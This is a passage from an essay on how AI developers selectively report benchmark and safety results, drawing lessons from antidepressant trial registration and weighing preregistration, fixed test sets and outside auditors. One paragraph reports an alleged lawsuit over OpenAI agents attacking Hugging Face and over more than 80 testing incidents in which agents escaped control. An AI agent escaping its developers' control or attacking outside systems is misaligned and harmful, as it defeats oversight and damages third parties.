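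Some evidence supports this view. Outsiders quickly spotted Meta's swap on Chatbot Arena and the missing score on xAI's Grok 3 chart, and buyers can check independent rankings such as Artificial Analysis's, sometimes on launch day. Ho and colleagues also conclude that models do no better on the benchmarks their developers report than on others. If they are right, there may be little industry-wide inflation to discount, although their test could have missed a modest amount.

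Most of the economic models assume that readers discount chosen results correctly, so they can't show whether readers do. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 414 students at two New York universities. Each game used an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of the balls in a yellow one. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, then chose which of those balls to show to another student, the receiver. The receiver guessed the probability that the urn was red. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. Both knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

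When the sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, the correct answer was 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, which was also the receivers' average guess. When the sender could choose which of 50 balls to show, an A gave almost no information about the urn, since even a yellow urn would produce at least one A more than 99% of the time. If senders always showed their best ball, the correct answer was about 0.50, but the average guess fell only to 0.64.

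Some senders didn't always show their best ball, so an A did carry a little information. Even allowing for that, receivers' guesses about a single ball chosen from 50 were about ten points too high. Across the versions of the game with selection, receivers made 64% to 80% of the necessary correction. They also guessed 10 to 15 points too high when a sender who could have shown everything showed nothing. Farina and colleagues cite earlier studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which real businesses also hid more than unravelling predicts.

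Professional buyers have more experience and more money at stake than the students did. But the students played 30 rounds, learned the truth after each one, and always knew how many balls the sender had drawn. A company choosing an AI model gets less feedback and doesn't know how many tests the developer ran. Experts can also take a launch score too literally, as the European AI Office employee did when o3's FrontierMath score alarmed them.

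The experiment also gives a reason not to be too cynical about developers. In the two versions of the game where senders could show three balls out of 10 or 50, between 9% and 17% of them avoided showing misleadingly good balls when the urn was yellow, even though this lowered their earnings. Companies also publish some unflattering results, but the students gave up only about $5 to $10 each over a whole session, so the comparison is limited.

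Even if buyers discount selected results correctly on average, their scepticism pushes honest developers to select results too. Suppose every buyer assumes that developers run five tests and report the best result. If a developer runs only one test and its model passes, buyers should put the chance that the model is good at 64%, but they will put it at 52%. A good model fails a single test 30% of the time, and buyers who see that failure will assume it failed all five and put the chance that it is good at only 3%. By running five tests and reporting the best, the developer can reduce the chance of having no pass to report from 30% to 0.2%.

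## Rules that would limit the choice of results

If buyers assume that every developer shows only its best results, a developer that stops doing so loses sales. Developers therefore have little reason to stop on their own, so a rule for all of them might work better. Medicine has had such rules for about twenty years. A regulator kept a full list of the trials, so researchers can measure how selectively companies reported their results before and after the rules.

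### The antidepressant trials missing from the journals

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA receives the plan for each trial before the trial begins, so a company can't hide a bad trial from the agency or change a trial's main outcome afterwards. The FDA also publishes its reviews, so outsiders can compare them with the results published in medical journals.

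In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* gives their counts:

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Favourable in print | Unfavourable in print | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfavourable or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the published trials, 94% appeared favourable, but the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials, published or not, to be favourable. The drugs' average benefit over a placebo was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files (0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31).

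Doctors couldn't have corrected for selective reporting of antidepressant trials by taking the same amount off every published figure. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the apparent effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the published data, and that of nefazodone was 41% smaller. Fluoxetine had no unpublished trials, so the papers must have inflated its effect through how they presented the results.

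*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers these 74 trials and 31 others. In ten of the 52 trials that the FDA had not judged favourable, the published paper reported a favourable result by leaving out bad outcomes or by swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. An AI developer does much the same if it scores a test in several ways and reports only the best result.

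### What registration changed

A clinical trial register is a public list where researchers enter a trial before they start it. The main American register opened in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 US law then made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results.

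*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 favourable trials were published. Of the 15 unfavourable trials, seven (47%) were published as unfavourable, up from 11% for the older drugs. The published effect size was 0.29 and the FDA's was 0.24, so the inflation had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. As a share of the FDA's figure, it fell less, from 32% to 21%.

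That study's list of trials gives another hint that registration helped. All 22 trials with a registry number were published in some form, while six of the eight without one were not. But the unregistered trials may simply have been older, and five of the six unpublished ones tested the same drug, vilazodone.

Registration didn't stop companies from presenting bad results favorably. Two registered trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, had each failed to show a significant benefit. The company published both in one paper and changed the planned method of accounting for patients who dropped out. The new analysis showed a significant benefit. The results of the separate trials begin on the fifth page of the paper's results section. Outsiders could spot the change in analysis because the FDA had the original plan.

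Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role in the improvement but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of it anyway. Enforcement has been weak. By their account, companies and other sponsors had accrued more than $5 billion in fines for late or missing results, and the government hadn't collected them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI developers in the United States don't need an agency's approval to sell a model, so no agency holds a full list of their tests. A register alone would be less effective for AI tests than for drug trials. A drug trial needs hundreds of patients, and a company that wants to use one for approval has to tell the FDA in advance. An AI developer can run a benchmark in private and see the score before deciding whether to register the test.

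Trials are also harder to define for AI models than for drugs. A drug stays the same from one trial to the next, but a model changes throughout its training, and its developer may test hundreds of checkpoints to see whether the training is working. A register that listed all of those tests would be nearly useless to readers, so a workable rule would probably cover only models that the developer is considering for release.

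Anyone with access to a released AI model can repeat a public benchmark, often within days, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years. Rules would therefore help most with results that outsiders can't reproduce, such as those from private tests, unreleased variants and many safety tests.

### Registering tests before running them

Under a registration rule, a developer would publish its list of tests, the settings and any pass marks before seeing the results. It could no longer drop a test afterwards because of a bad score, switch to a more favorable scoring rule or move a safety threshold. The STREAM checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to safety reports already has an item on whether the developer registered in advance what would change its conclusions.

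Even if a developer had to register its tests in advance, it would still choose which ones to register. If it secretly ran twenty tests and then registered ten that its model won, its perfect table would be no better evidence than an unregistered one. Registration would then do harm, because readers would trust the table more.

The best protection is to register tests whose questions don't exist yet. A developer could commit in the spring to publishing its model's score on fixing software bugs that programmers will report in the summer. It could still guess which kinds of test would suit its model, but it couldn't try out the questions before committing.

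A public plan for testing dangerous capabilities could help an attacker by revealing what the developer doesn't test. The developer could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it. When the developer later releases the plan or shows it to a government institute, whoever reads it can confirm that it is the original. A developer could still cheat by filing several plans and revealing only the one that fits the results, so the registry would need to count each developer's filings and publish the count.

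Strict registration also has a drawback, because developers sometimes discover only during a run that part of a test is broken. A sensible rule would let them depart from the plan if they say so and explain why. OpenAI's list of the 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks that wouldn't run reliably is a good model for such an explanation.

### A fixed set of tests, reported in full

Developers could also agree to report the same tests at every launch. They could then no longer choose which benchmarks to report, and readers would notice a missing result at once. Developers could still choose the model variant, scaffold and reasoning effort, unless the agreement fixed those as well.

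The main objection to requiring a fixed set of tests is that developers would train for them. Suppose this raises a model's scores by three points without making it better at other work. If every developer does it, the ranking stays the same and all the scores are three points too high, but a developer that refuses will see its model score three points below an equally good rival. Leading models' scores often differ by less than that, so even reluctant developers would be under pressure to train for the tests.

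Writing new questions for each round would reduce the problem, since a model can't memorise questions written after it was trained, but a developer can still train it for a familiar format. Keeping the questions secret also helps, but then readers have to trust whoever runs the test. A tester who uses the model through its developer's servers also has to send the questions to the developer.

Tests would need replacing as models approach the maximum score. An outside committee would be better placed to do this than the developers because it sells no models, so it wouldn't invite the doubts about motives that OpenAI did when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified.

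A single set of required tests can't suit every product. A company that makes video generators has no use for a mathematics test, and a company whose product has an unusual strength needs a way to show it. Requiring a common core of tests for each kind of product, while letting developers add others that they label as their own choice, would solve most of this problem. The economics of disclosure gives some support to this compromise, since limiting a seller's choice usually makes results more informative, but a little freedom can help.

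### A count of the variants

A rule could require developers to publish the number of variants they tested beside the best variant's score, so that readers could correct for luck. Developers could still pick the best variant, but they could not present the best of 27 as if it were the only one tested.

A rough count of the variants tested would be nearly as useful as an exact one, which developers might object reveals too much about how they work. On Chatbot Arena, with a chance error of 10 rating points, the highest score among 11 equally good variants will be about 16 points too high on average, and the highest among 50 will be about 22 points too high. If a developer reported only "11 to 50 variants", readers would therefore know the right correction to within about six points. If it reported no number, the correction could be anywhere from zero to more than 20 points.

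Defining a variant is the hard part. A developer could describe 27 slightly different models as one model with 27 settings.

Nobody outside a company could verify its count of purely internal tests, but a platform that runs tests for the company already has that number. The Arena could publish it now, although its policy doesn't require it to.

### Auditors who publish scores on launch day

The most ambitious proposal would shift much of the testing from developers to outside auditors. A developer would give an auditor access to the final model at least a week before launch. The auditor would run the tests in a standard setup used for every company and in the developer's own setup, then publish both scores on launch day. For Heron, readers would see 62% with plain software next to 78% with the developer's software and the longest reasoning.

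This would remove the developer's choice of which setup to show. It would also largely fix comparison tables, which could use the auditor's scores for rival models from the same setup instead of scores copied from old announcements. Outside scores would arrive while people are still writing about the model, rather than weeks or months later. ARC Prize's twelve scores for GPT-6 Astra come close to this, although many news reports repeated only the highest.

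Even if an auditor runs the tests, the developer could still influence the results in two ways. If it tells the auditor which tests to run, it can leave out the ones it expects to do badly on. The auditor could avoid this by choosing the tests itself or by running the common core of tests. The developer could also submit a better version of the model than the one it releases, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. The auditor could catch a large difference by buying ordinary access after the launch and repeating some of the tests.

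The main drawbacks are security risk and delay. Giving another organisation access to an unreleased model makes a leak more likely, and even a week's delay could let a rival launch first. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the model, though, because it can send requests to the developer's own computers.

The harder problem is money. An auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income has a reason to keep that developer happy, even if nobody ever asks it to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises related worries about audits of safety controls. A firm might examine controls that it helped to design, or it might agree to look at only a few risks, and customers could then mistake its narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Desai recommends that auditors disclose their business ties and state what they left out. (Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so stricter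 standards for auditors could be good for its business.)

Disclosure may not be enough if the developer can pick its auditor. Suppose three auditors measure the same model, each with an independent chance error of 2.5 points. The highest of the three scores will be about two points too high on average, so a developer that hires all three and publishes only the highest score gains as much as it would from testing three variants. Auditors would have less incentive to please developers if they were paid by an industry fund that no developer controls. The contract also needs to let the auditor publish without the developer's permission, which METR could not do in one of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic.

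Few developers would volunteer to follow such rules, since vague comparisons tend to help whoever is launching a model. But if one leading company accepted an audit, others could follow, because buyers would know that they could have done the same and would begin to see a refusal as a bad sign. Large customers could speed this up by requiring audited scores before they sign a contract.

### What the rules required in December 2026

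None of the main rules would make a developer publish a full list of its tests.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Who receives the results? | Must unfavourable results become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The public, in summary | Yes, for large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk |
| EU code of practice | No, but it supports a binding law | Mainly the regulator | Only in summary, and not always |
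| US law on deceptive advertising | Yes | Nobody, by default | No, unless hiding them makes a claim misleading |
| White House accord | No | A committee of the company's board | No |

**SB 53** is a California law from September 2025. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that any developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so they can comply without publishing any test results.

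Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and any involvement of outside evaluators. The law firm ZwillGen puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue. These developers can't leave out a result because it is alarming. But the duty covers only assessments they carry out under their own safety frameworks, so they still have a good deal of influence over which tests are run. They also have plenty of room to choose what to emphasise in a summary. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), developers that already give this information in a system card meet the requirement.

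Late amendments weakened the law. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The new maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The amendments also exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally go to a state agency, which keeps them confidential. The reporting duty doesn't cover ordinary capability scores, so the law wouldn't have affected xAI's Grok 3 chart or Google's MMLU comparison.

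The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter tell the EU's AI Office how they assessed their most advanced models, but publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The regulator may therefore learn of unfavourable results that customers never see.

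This rule comes closest of the four to the FDA's position, because a public body receives the reports. But Turner's team could count the missing trials only because the FDA publishes its reviews. If the AI Office released its files after a few years, even with the dangerous details blacked out, researchers could compare them with what companies told the public at launch.

**US law on deceptive advertising** lets the Federal Trade Commission act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Leaving out an important fact can make a claim misleading, but a company that makes no claim about a test generally has no duty to reveal its score. The law could plausibly apply to a case like Llama 4, but Meta would have pointed to its disclosure that the version was experimental.

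A state case may show how far this kind of law can go. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law over an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state has yet to prove its case, and the allegation concerns incidents rather than benchmark scores, but it is still about a company publishing only part of a count. The larger number came out because a state with legal powers was asking. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would mean little to OpenAI unless the court finds a very large number of violations.

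**The White House accord** of September 2026 would help readers of launch results the least. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to have an outside auditor assess whether their safety controls work. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. The article mentions no duty to publish the findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

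The companies have since promised to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor or what counts as independence. The auditors will examine safety controls, but the commitments don't require them to check the scores in a launch table. The accord would also let a company launch its next model without telling customers about a damning audit.
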